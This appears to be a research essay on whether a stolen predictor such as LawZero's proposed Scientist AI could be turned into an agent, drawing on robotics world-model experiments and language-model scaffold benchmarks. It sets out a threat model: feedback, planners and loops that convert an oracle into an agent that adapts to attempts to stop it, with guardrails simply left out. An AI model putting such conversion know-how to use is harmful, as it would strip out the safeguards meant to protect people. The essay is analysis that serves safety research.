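Bengio and colleagues compare a harmful outcome that is hard to bring about to a needle in a haystack. An optimizer can find it reliably only if it gets a signal when it is moving closer. Their training method doesn't provide that signal, but a thief can add one.

Suppose, as in the chatbot example, that a task takes 10,000 choices and a random guess at each has a 1% chance of being right. Someone who guesses all of them at once and learns only whether the whole set was correct would need about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ attempts. If they instead learned after each guess whether it was right, they would need about 100 attempts per choice, or a million in total. That total would almost always fall between 970,000 and 1,030,000.

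The advantage depends on how often the feedback comes. If the guesser learns only whether a whole group of choices was right, the expected number of attempts rises quickly with the size of the group:

| Choices per group | Expected attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million |
| 2 | 50 million |
| 4 | 250 billion |
| 10 | 10²³ |
| 10,000 | 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

This is an illustration, not a model of any real training run. Real feedback is often noisy, and the right choice at one step may depend on earlier choices. But a neural network does not have to learn each choice separately, because an update that improves one answer often improves similar ones. Reinforcement learning supplies this kind of feedback.

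In the theorem's terms, feedback raises C_bad. If the dangerous share started at 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ and half of a thief's training runs succeeded, C_bad for that training would have to be at least 5 × 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁹. The inequality would still hold, but it would not rule out the thief's success.

A planner can get feedback without any retraining. It can query the Predictor for the probability of reaching the goal after each candidate step, and use the forecasts to judge whether it is getting closer. With 100 options at each of 10,000 steps, checking every option once takes a million queries. This works only if the Predictor can recognize a good first step long before the goal is near, which is much harder than judging a finished plan. But a Predictor that could do so would give the planner the signal that LawZero kept out of training.

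Real-world feedback is harder to get for some goals than for others. A program can try to break into a copy of a computer system many thousands of times and learn immediately whether each attempt worked, but nobody can rehearse a political takeover that way. For goals where feedback is hard to get, a thief would depend more on the accuracy of the Predictor's forecasts.

### What the designers say about conversion

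LawZero's researchers have never claimed that the Predictor would be hard to turn into an agent. In the executive summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and his co-authors warned that bad actors could turn the system into an "unguarded agent", perhaps for military or economic purposes. They explained in general terms that someone could do this by asking the system what to do to achieve a goal and continually feeding it the observations that follow from each action. They listed three safeguards: technical guardrails derived from the Scientist AI, security measures around its use, and laws. Only the laws remain once someone has stolen the weights, because the security has already failed and the thief can leave out the guardrails.

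Fornasiere and colleagues accept that an ordinary language model easily acquires goals. They note that a context that sets up a goal is often enough to give the model one, because it imitates people. Contextualization should make this route less direct, but it does nothing to stop a planner, which does not depend on imitation.

They also write that the Scientist AI has no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world, and that users have no way to give it one. That second claim may be true of people who use LawZero's interface, but someone with the weights could connect the Predictor to a program that chooses and runs experiments.

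Bengio answered the question most directly in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He explained that the Predictor can estimate whether an action would achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and that these questions are enough to "produce a policy out of it". The host, Rob Wiblin, then recalled the criticism that an oracle (an AI system that only answers questions) would be too easy to convert into an agent with what amounts to the one-line planner. Bengio replied "Yes, exactly" when Wiblin asked whether LawZero meant to do basically that while preserving some of the original safety.

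After the guardrail, LawZero plans to build an agentic Scientist AI, in which the same neural network would judge whether an action serves the user's goal and whether it would cause harm. Bengio wants to train the two abilities together, because a separately trained agent could learn to find the guardrail's mistakes. He expects the agentic version to need about as much computing power as the most advanced models, and to take years rather than months.

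Those costs are a poor measure of what a thief would have to spend. LawZero wants a competitive agent with safety guarantees. A thief could do without the guarantees and would have a trained Predictor, so much of the expensive work would already be done.

Some of LawZero's plans would make the thief's work even easier. Wiblin pointed out that earlier language models had broad knowledge but were bad at navigating web pages, and he asked whether the Scientist AI might have the same problem. Bengio said that LawZero could train it on records of what various agents did and what happened next. The Predictor would then be better at predicting the effects of everyday actions, and a planner needs those predictions. Bengio also wants the system to estimate how reliable its own answers are, so that the guardrail can reject unreliable ones. A thief's planner could use the same estimates to avoid actions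 that look good only because the Predictor's forecasts are wrong.

Bengio said the guarantee is that the AI will not do something bad of its own accord, and that it does not cover bad people using the AI. Someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail" or tell the AI to fend for itself. He concluded that technical safety is not enough and that countries need to agree on who controls powerful AI.

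### Is a classifier of chess moves an agent?

Some readers of the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* doubted that the line between predictors and agents is as sharp as the paper suggested. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one critic took up the paper's contrast between a chess engine, which has a goal, and a classifier, which does not. The critic said they could easily train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality, and that it would become an agent as soon as someone called its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications", without any change to the model.

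The example works because a chess move's quality depends on whether it helps to win, so the labels already contain the goal, and playing the top-rated move is enough to pursue it. A classifier that named each move's opening would not become a good player however it was relabeled. LawZero's Predictor is more flexible than either, because the user can change the goal with every question.

A defender of the general approach replied that agency is a matter of degree and depends on training. The most agentic extreme is a system that takes many actions per second for years and learns from a company's share price. Current language models trained with reinforcement learning are much less agentic than that, since they learn from outcomes over shorter periods. The other extreme is a system whose training score depends only on its outputs and not on what they cause. The defender thought such a system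 was much less likely to be a powerful agent. A bit of scaffolding might turn it into one, but being able to choose not to add the scaffolding is an important difference.

That difference matters to a developer who wants to avoid building an agent, but after a theft, the thief decides whether to build one. The critic agreed that LawZero's proposals would push away from agency but doubted that developers could easily avoid the conversion. The critic thought people could scaffold an agent by accident whenever an oracle's answers regularly influenced the world. A system that predicts agents over long periods would also learn how they achieve their goals.

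Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter argued that anyone who acts on the system's advice has made it an agent. The reply was that powerful agents are worrying because they select outputs to cause an outcome even when people try to prevent it. If people plan to respond differently, such an agent changes its output to get the same result, whereas an oracle gives its best estimate of the truth however people will respond.

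The reply's author accepted that a user could get more agency out of an oracle by asking it for a plan or by connecting it to the world through a scaffold that runs in a loop. The author was much less worried about a single requested plan than about the loop, because the loop could in principle produce dangerous agency as easily as reinforcement learning over long periods.

The reply did not explain why, but the difference shows when something goes wrong. If a plan has 20 steps and someone blocks the third, the plan fails unless its author foresaw the problem. A loop would add the blocked step to the context and query the Predictor for the best action in the new situation. It would keep adjusting to people's attempts to stop it, even though each of the Predictor's answers was only an honest forecast.

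## Experiments that add a planner to a learned world model

Robotics researchers already run predictors in loops like this. They train a model on video, use it to forecast the results of different movements, carry out the movement with the best forecast, and repeat. These experiments are the closest laboratory equivalent of adding a planner to a stolen predictor, because researchers often train the model to predict before they give it a task.

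### V-JEPA 2 and a planner for robot arms

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a video model at Meta in two stages. The first used more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers hid parts of each clip, and the model learned to predict a numerical summary of what was missing. The videos had no record of actions, so after this stage the model could forecast how a scene might develop, but not how it would develop if a robot arm moved left.

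In the second stage, the researchers added that ability by freezing the video model and training a new network of 300 million parameters on top of it. This network predicts the next frame's summary from the current frame and the arm's movement. It was trained on less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failed attempts, and the researchers did not give the network any information about what each person was trying to do or whether it worked. The result was still only a predictor, since neither stage rewarded it for bringing anything about.

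A photograph of the desired result specified the goal. A planner sampled hundreds of possible movements, and the model predicted the outcome of each. The planner kept the movements whose predicted outcomes were closest to the photograph, sampled new ones near them, and repeated this ten times. The arm then made the chosen movement, the camera took a new picture, and the process started again. In one set of tests, the planner looked only one movement ahead. This makes it almost the same as the one-line planner, except that it scored movements by how close their predicted outcomes were to a photograph instead of by a probability. Each choice took 16 seconds on one graphics card.

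Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy trained on over a million robot recordings, which they fine-tuned to imitate the human operators in the remote-control data.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
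| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The researchers gave the planner a lot of help. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and switched between them on a fixed schedule. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked, and limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the data.

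Another predictor did much worse with the same kind of planner. Cosmos is an NVIDIA video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, and Assran and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same robot data. It reached the right position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. Generating video is slow, so each movement took four minutes even though the planner tried only a tenth as many candidates as with the first predictor. The comparison therefore reflects how slow it is to search with Cosmos as much as how good its forecasts are.

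The need for extra photographs is a general weakness of this kind of planner. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) built predictors on V-JEPA 2 and four other vision models and tested them mainly on simulated robot tasks. When the planner simulated five steps ahead, it reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only if the target was at most five to ten steps away, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend this range.

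Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator, which makes no prediction errors, and success still fell from 92% to 41% as the goal moved from five steps away to twenty. The planner failed because it scored simulated futures by how much they looked like the goal, and a robot often has to move away from the goal first, for example to get its gripper into position. With the learned model, success on distant goals reached only 30% when the planner replanned after each movement, 47% when it simulated all the way to the goal, and 76% when it was given nearby sub-goals from an expert's run.

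LawZero's Predictor might avoid this problem, because a planner could query it for the probability of eventually reaching the goal, and an accurate answer would already account for detours.

### Dreamer 4 and practice inside a predictor

A planner has to search before every action. The alternative is to train an agent by reinforcement learning on experience that the predictor simulates, until the agent can act without searching.

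*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which did this for the video game Minecraft. The researchers trained a world model with 2 billion parameters on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including every key press and mouse movement, to predict the next images from the player's actions. They then fine-tuned it to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict when a task would earn a reward. In the last stage, the agent practised only on the world model's forecasts. The main network stayed frozen, and training changed only small output layers that choose actions and estimate future reward.

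The agent never played the real game before the final test, which consisted of 1,000 games of one hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes on average to find a diamond, or about 24,000 keyboard and mouse actions. Hafner and colleagues guided the agent with a fixed sequence of sub-tasks, so it did not have to work out the order of the steps.

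They compared several ways of building the agent. An agent fine-tuned from Gemma 3, Google's model for images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Among agents that only imitated players, the one that started from the world model's weights did better than those that started from Gemma 3 or from random weights. This supports the idea that predictors are a good starting point for agents, but part of the advantage may come from familiarity with the game, since the world model had learned from Minecraft recordings and Gemma 3 from general data. Practice inside the world model then improved on imitation, especially for the hardest items.

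Hafner and colleagues also measured how much action data the world model needed. They trained versions on all the video but gave them the players' actions for only part of it. With 100 hours of actions, the model gained 85% or 100% of the benefit of having all the actions, depending on the measure of image quality. With 10 hours, it gained 53% or 75%. The model also applied what it had learned about actions in the ordinary game world to two very different worlds that it had seen only in video without actions. Hafner and colleagues tested only the accuracy of the forecasts. They did not train agents inside the versions with fewer actions, so nobody knows how well such agents would play.

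The world model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Human players could complete 14 of the 16 tasks they tried inside the simulation.

LawZero's rules would forbid this kind of training, but a thief could ignore them. Simulated practice could replace real feedback for goals that nobody can rehearse in the real world, but the agent would also learn tricks that work only in simulation, because the forecasts are wrong.

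### Video predictors that output actions

Several groups in 2026 skipped both the search and the simulated practice, and trained video predictors to produce a robot's movements directly.

Researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford describe one of the simplest conversions in *Cosmos Policy* (2026). They took a video generator with 2 billion parameters and, without changing the network's design, inserted the robot's movements into the video as extra frames. The model then learned to predict movements the same way it predicts images. They used 15 to 80 human demonstrations for each of four tasks on a real two-armed robot, such as folding a shirt and putting sweets in a zip-lock bag. The average score was 93.6 out of 100.

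Most of that performance did not depend on the video training. When the researchers trained from random weights on the same demonstrations, average success in simulation fell by only 3.9 percentage points. The drop was larger on the real robot, where the shirt-folding score fell from 99.5 to 80.8 and the movements became so jerky that the researchers stopped testing for fear of damaging the robot.

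The same model can also predict the result of a proposed movement and estimate how good that result is, which is enough for a simple planner. But planning did not work well when the model was trained only on demonstrations, because nearly all of them showed successful attempts and the model could not predict mistakes such as the robot losing its grip on the bag. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 648 recordings of robots attempting the tasks, including failures. Choosing the best of several proposed movements then raised the average score on two difficult tasks by 12.5 points, though each choice took about five seconds.

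In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a larger video generator (14 billion parameters) and about 500 hours of varied robot data. On new tasks and in new surroundings, their system made more than twice as much progress as leading robot policies built from models of images and text. It adapted to a different robot after 30 minutes of play data from that robot.

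Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One from Infinity*, give the clearest evidence of how much of the ability comes from the predictor. They froze a newer version of V-JEPA 2 and trained a module of only 60 million parameters to read movements from its internal activity. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, the system succeeded 98% of the time after 15 hours of training on one graphics card. On three tasks with a real humanoid robot, using about 170 demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 77% to 90% of trials, compared with 30% to 57% for a leading robot policy.

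On a harder version of LIBERO, the system succeeded 60% of the time when the frozen predictor processed short video clips, which carry information about what is likely to happen next. Success fell to 46% or less when the same predictor processed each image separately. Making the frozen predictor almost four times larger raised success from 51% to 60%, while making the trained module four times larger raised it only to 53%.

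However, the predictive knowledge was not ready to use, because the module had to learn to forecast both the movements and the future in which the robot carries out its instructions. When the module learned to forecast only the movements, success fell from 60% to 18%.

*Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models* (2026) similarly reports that a larger video model and more video improved a robot's success without additional action data. The robot used the video model's knowledge without generating video, and it succeeded at some tasks with soft or repeatedly rearranged objects where a video-generating system failed.

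All these systems learned their goals from people's demonstrations. A thief using this approach would need examples of someone achieving the goal or a similar one, whereas the planner for V-JEPA 2 needed only a photograph.

### When better predictions do not give better control

A different set of experiments shows that a better predictor often would not give a thief a better agent, although the results so far suggest that it would.

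Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, tested whether video generators help an existing agent to make decisions. The agent, usually a large vision-language model, proposed several plans. The generator produced a video of what each plan would lead to, and the agent chose the plan with the best predicted result. The researchers tested the generators as released and again after further training on examples of actions and their results. For Stable Video Diffusion, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the results were:

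| Task | Agent alone | With the released generator | With action training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 57.7% | 61.0% |
| Find the place shown in a picture | 35.4% | 40.3% | 43.1% |
| Explore a building and answer a question (score) | 45.7 | 46.9 | 46.4 |
| Handle objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 44.0% | 46.5% |

The generator helped with recognition and navigation, where it mainly had to predict how a view changes as the camera moves. It hardly helped with handling objects, which depends on contact and friction. The gain there was two percentage points, or four of 200 trials, which could easily be chance.

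Success depended more on whether the predicted video matched the agent's proposed action than on how attractive the video was. For example, a beautiful video of a corridor doesn't help a planner evaluate a left turn if the generator ignored the instruction to turn left. Training on action data improved this match. After this training, the small Stable Video Diffusion did better at recognition than Wan2.1, a released generator with 14 billion parameters, which reached 58.3%. But the best recognition result, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator, without any action training. A sufficiently good general predictor may therefore make up for the missing action data.

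Ye and colleagues concluded that better video prediction translates directly into better robot performance. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding, but the two are probably compatible. Ye and colleagues trained all their models to link video with a robot's movements, so the models that predicted video better also better predicted the effects of the robot's own movements. Many of the generators that Zhang and colleagues tested had no such training and received the proposed actions only as text.

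Researchers found the gap between prediction and control before they began testing video generators. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running animal. More accurate models tended to give better control when accuracy was measured on data from expert runs. The researchers found no clear relationship between accuracy and control when they used data that covered the full range of situations.

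They also searched for changes to the last layer of one of the pole-balancing models, about 1% of its parameters, that would make the planner fail without making the predictions less accurate. The planner's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the measured accuracy rose slightly. Such a model would rarely arise by accident, but the result shows that a model can score well on accuracy and still have a fault that severely harms control. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) later surveyed the field in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and reported that accuracy and the quality of actions are often uncorrelated.

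Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, isolated one cause of failure in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each situation. Six matter to the task, such as the key's position, and six do not, such as the position of a wandering object. The researchers added errors to one group or the other. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% led to success rates of 97% and 37%, because the first was wrong mostly about irrelevant details and the second mostly about the agent, key and door. Across 55 models, success correlated weakly with total error (−0.25) and strongly with error on the six relevant numbers (−0.84).

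The goal determines which prediction errors matter. When Wang and colleagues changed the task so that a previously irrelevant colour determined which of two goals was safe, the ranking of the models changed. Models trained on data also tended to mispredict rare but decisive events, which hardly affect the average error.

The distance to the goal also affects how well a planner works. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a small world model on a navigation task. When predicting a single step, the most accurate version had about one-seventh the error of the least accurate. The more accurate versions planned better for nearby goals, but the two most accurate did worse than random actions for distant goals. This is an extreme case from a single simple task, but it shows that choosing a model by its short-range accuracy can lead to the wrong choice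 for a long plan.

For these reasons, robotics researchers increasingly test world models by using them to complete tasks, according to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026). A thief would have to do the same to find out whether a stolen predictor was good enough, because its training score would not be sufficient evidence.

### What carries over to a predictor of statements

The experiments show that adding a planner or a small network can turn a predictor into a working agent without changing the predictor's weights. None of them used a predictor of general statements about the world, and the tasks were in several ways easier than most goals a thief would have.

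In these experiments, the possible actions were known in advance. A movement of the robot arm was a list of seven numbers, and a Minecraft action was a combination of keys and one of 121 mouse movements, so a program could generate candidates. A plan to defraud a bank is a text, and almost all random texts are useless, so the thief would need something to propose sensible plans. This could be an ordinary language model, or perhaps LawZero's Explainer. The quality of the proposals matters a great deal. In the navigation task of Zhang and colleagues, a simple rule-based agent succeeded 2% of the time alone and 21% with the action-trained Stable Video Diffusion, while the vision-language model achieved 35% without any generator. Alrasheed and colleagues found that even a capable robot policy improved, from 65% to 77% success, when a world model chose among eight of its proposals.

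The goals were also easy to check. A camera shows within seconds whether the cup has moved, so the planner can correct a bad forecast almost immediately. Someone trying to manipulate an election might have to wait months for equally clear evidence.

A predictor of statements would be easier to use in other respects. Internet video rarely records what someone did in a form that a robot can copy, which is why V-JEPA 2 needed its 62 hours of robot data. Text routinely describes both actions and their results, and LawZero plans to train its Predictor on questions about interventions. A thief might therefore need no additional action data for ordinary activities, but would probably need some for unfamiliar software or equipment.

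The mismatch between accuracy and control would take a different form with the Predictor. A video model has to predict everything in view, including details irrelevant to the task. A planner could query the Predictor about the goal directly, so errors about irrelevant details would do less harm. But the Predictor could have a low average error in training and still be wrong about the few facts on which a particular plan depends.

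Long tasks worked best when people broke them into stages, using extra photographs for the robot arm and a list of sub-tasks for Minecraft. The video models could not supply these stages. A predictor trained on written accounts of how people complete long projects might supply them, because a thief could ask it which intermediate results would make the final goal more likely.

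## Experiments that wrap language predictors in scaffolds

Language models are the closest existing equivalent to a predictor that covers the whole world, and researchers have put them inside agents since at least 2022. A scaffold adds agency without changing the model's weights, so a thief could try one without paying for training.

The thief could arrange the parts in three ways. With imitation, the scaffold has the Predictor predict what a capable person would do next, carries out that action, adds the result to the context and repeats the process. With scoring, the scaffold lists possible actions, the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to achieve the goal, and the scaffold carries out the one with the highest estimate. With advice, the thief already has an agent, such as a downloaded language model that can operate a computer, and the Predictor only evaluates the agent's plans.

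An imitator gets its goal from the imagined person, a scoring scaffold gets its goal from the thief's queries, and an advised agent already had a goal before it had access to the Predictor. Better forecasts can only make the advised agent more effective at pursuing that goal.

### Where the candidate actions come from

Scoring and advice both require options to evaluate. LawZero's Predictor returns a probability for a statement it is given, so it cannot answer an open question such as "What should I do next?" A scaffold could in principle try every possible text, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ commands of 20 words.

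The Predictor could still write a command one word at a time. Bengio and colleagues explain that it could reproduce an ordinary language model's output by estimating, for each possible next word, how likely the text is to continue with that word, whatever follows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this would take 50,000 queries per word, or a million for a 20-word command. Repeatedly halving the vocabulary would be much quicker. The scaffold could ask whether the next word is in the first half of the dictionary, pick a half at random with the probability that the Predictor gives, and repeat the process within that half. Sixteen questions would be enough to select a word, so the command would take 320 queries. An ordinary language model needs only 20 runs, because each run gives the probabilities of all possible next words at once. The Predictor would be slower but still usable if it answered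 such unusual questions accurately.

The Explainer looks like a more natural source because it proposes statements. Bengio and colleagues compare these statements to the chains of thought that language models write before answering.

A thief could use the Explainer to plan by asking it to explain a success that has not happened yet. Suppose the query is whether a shop's sales doubled in March. The Explainer might propose that the shop cut its prices or that a competitor closed. The owner can cut prices, and the Predictor could then estimate how well that would work.

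But an Explainer trained on records of the past would tend to propose the usual causes of an event, which the thief may be unable to bring about. Its proposals might also be too general to carry out. For example, "the shop cut its prices" does not include the new prices. Nobody can test this until LawZero has trained an Explainer. An ordinary language model is a more practical source of candidates, because it readily writes sensible commands and anyone can download one.

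### Imitating a capable person

Imitation needs no list of candidate actions, because the scaffold carries out whatever action the model predicts the person would take next. The simplest common scaffold of this kind is ReAct, in which a model alternates between writing down its reasoning and acting, with both recorded in one growing context. Yao and colleagues first tested ReAct in 2022 on PaLM, a Google base model with no training as an agent. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, PaLM beat systems trained specifically for simulated household chores and online shopping.

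Base models can therefore act in simple settings, but harder tasks seem to require skills that are hard to learn from ordinary text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that could solve difficult reasoning problems but had seen no examples of tool use. After both received the same introductory training as agents, it did substantially worse than a rival base model on most agent tests. Adding examples of tool use to its earlier training closed much of the gap.

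The comparison with the rival model is weak evidence because the two models differed in other ways. The improvement from adding tool-use examples is stronger evidence. A Predictor trained on a lot of text about software, but on few records of people using it, would probably also imitate those people poorly. Training the Predictor on records of what agents did, as Bengio proposes, would remove some of that weakness.

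Contextualization would change how a thief has to prompt the model. An ordinary base model continues any text, so a scaffold can supply the beginning of an expert's work log and have the model continue it. A contextualized Predictor would treat the log as evidence that somebody wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection against prompt injection, in which an instruction hidden in a document takes control of a model. The Predictor would treat the instruction as something somebody wrote and would have no tendency to obey it.

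The stolen predictor would not obey a thief's instructions, but the thief could ask how likely it is that an expert hired for the task typed a particular command next. Contextualization, which labels each training text with its source, might even make imitation more precise, because the thief could specify a skilled writer in the query. A base model has to infer the writer's skill from the style of the text.

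However, an accurate forecast of a person includes that person's mistakes. The imitator would also be prone to self-delusion, treating its own earlier moves as evidence of what an expert knew.

### Searching with a language model as the simulator

A scaffold that scores actions can in principle choose better ones than the people in the training data did, because it compares the predicted results of several. According to *TreeFlex* (2026), in most language-model searches the model proposes partial solutions and usually scores them too, and a fixed procedure selects which to explore next.

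RAP, from 2023, was an early example. One language model proposed moves, predicted the situation after each move and judged the result, while a Monte Carlo tree search chose which sequences of moves to simulate. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that a 33-billion-parameter model with this search beat GPT-4 reasoning step by step on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks. The smaller model was LLaMA, which Meta had trained only to predict text, while GPT-4 was a stronger model that OpenAI had trained as an assistant. But Blocksworld has fixed rules and few legal moves, so it suits search unusually well.

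WebDreamer applies the idea to websites, where a wrong click can place an order that nobody can undo. Before the agent clicks, a language model describes the probable result of each candidate click. A model then scores the descriptions, and the agent makes the click with the best score.

*WebWorld* (2026) reports tests of a similar search on MiniWob, a set of small web tasks. A model the researchers had trained to predict web pages worked better as a simulator than GPT-5. Comparing predicted pages in pairs gave substantially better results than scoring each page separately. A thief could also compare plans in pairs by querying the Predictor for the probability that one would do better than the other. The search could look five steps ahead with plain-language predictions but only two with full pages of code, because the code took up so much of the context.

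More advanced search methods added only a little to simple lookahead. The researchers concluded that world models are more useful for producing training data than for searching before each action. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) reports a similar result. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, tree search alone was not enough, but training an agent with a world model and letting it adjust how far it looked ahead raised the success rate from 71% to 89%.

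The design of the search can still matter a lot. *WebOperator* (2025) compares three search programs that all used GPT-4o on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic web tasks. WebOperator succeeded in 55% of tasks, against 36% and 37% for the other two. It explores the actual website and goes back when a path fails. No program can go back after an irreversible action, such as sending an email, so a thief would have to rely on the Predictor's forecasts for those actions.

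A scaffold can also learn while the language model's weights stay fixed. The survey describes LWM-Planner, which extracts important facts from its experience and adds them to later simulations. *TreeFlex* describes a system in which a separate network learned by reinforcement learning when to branch, go back or stop, without changes to the language model. A thief could therefore add feedback from the real world without retraining the Predictor, although the scaffold would then contain its own trained component.

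### Agents that can consult a world model

If the thief already has an agent, the simplest way to add a predictor is to give it to the agent as a tool. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with nine models. The tasks were to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find a place in a building, move objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. At each step, the agent could either act or first try an action in a simulator. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were as accurate as possible.

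| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

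Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator. Free and accurate information could never make an ideal agent do worse, so the problem was how the models used it. Some kept planning without making progress, and others misread the results. Agents that consulted the simulator more often tended to do worse, although this may be partly because they consulted it more on hard tasks. When Qian and colleagues instructed the models to simulate before every action, performance fell further.

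The simulator can help a more capable model on some tasks. With it, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, but it is well behind the best models of late 2026, which may use such a tool better.

A thief could avoid many of these failures by not leaving the decision to the agent. Qian and colleagues found that models tended to use a simulation to confirm a single guess. They suggest that an agent should propose several possibilities, simulate each one and compare the results. A fixed program can enforce that routine. Alrasheed and colleagues improved a robot policy this way, using a world model to choose among the policy's proposals.

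Forecasts can also serve as a check on an agent, as in LawZero's Guardrail. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a world model that forecasts whether a proposed action would lead to a risky situation and which safety rules it would break. Giving these forecasts more influence did not steadily improve safety. A guardrail that constrained the agent's actions could provide useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments. The guardrail could also reduce the number of tasks completed, and it required substantially more computation.

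A thief would use the predictor to forecast success instead of danger, so these results do not apply directly. But they show that an agent may gain little from forecasts even when the software forces it to consider them.

### Elaborate scaffolds against simple ones

Coding benchmarks give the clearest measurements of how much a scaffold adds, because many groups have run the same model in different scaffolds. The best known is SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix a real problem in an open-source program and hidden tests check the result.

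The choice of scaffold made a large difference with the models of 2024. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate ranged from 34% to 54% depending on the scaffold. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on 300 problems. The best one solved 147 problems, but 184 were solved by at least one scaffold and only 52 by all five.

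*ReCreate* treats the difference between 147 and 184 as ability that a better scaffold could bring out. Some of that difference is probably luck, since a model may try the same problem twice in the same scaffold and succeed only once.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracked how much scaffolds help over time. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop with the strongest model in the best scaffold built by outside developers. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised average success on SWE-bench by almost 40%. Until then, a new model in a simple loop did not match the previous generation's best agent. The gap later narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark had become too easy, or developers had not yet adapted their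 scaffolds to the new models.

Results from 2026 suggest that the narrowing was real for strong models. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of random resamples of the results, almost exactly the 50% expected if the two were equally good. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

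For GPT-5, METR used a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. Before each step, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several copies propose actions, and several others rate the proposals. Codex, a simple loop, beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples, but the difference was not statistically significant. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 did better with Triframe than with ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct. Rating proposals may therefore help some models but not others.

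In a larger comparison from October 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues ran three models with downloadable weights on 642 coding tasks, using three scaffolds. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add special tools for reading, searching and editing files. The numbers in brackets are how many of the 51 hardest tasks each combination of model and scaffold solved.

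| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

The scaffold made little difference for the two stronger models, even on the hardest tasks. Results for Inkling, the weakest of the three, varied by 7.5 percentage points across scaffolds. But Inkling did worst in one of the scaffolds with extra tools, and it did almost as well with the bare command line as in its best scaffold.

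Dan and colleagues calculated that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, and the choice of model only 2.7%. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks and between repeated runs. The choice of model explained little because all three models were good at these tasks. The low figure for scaffolds doesn't show that scaffolding is unimportant, because all three scaffolds provided the essential feature, a loop in which the model can run commands and see what happens.

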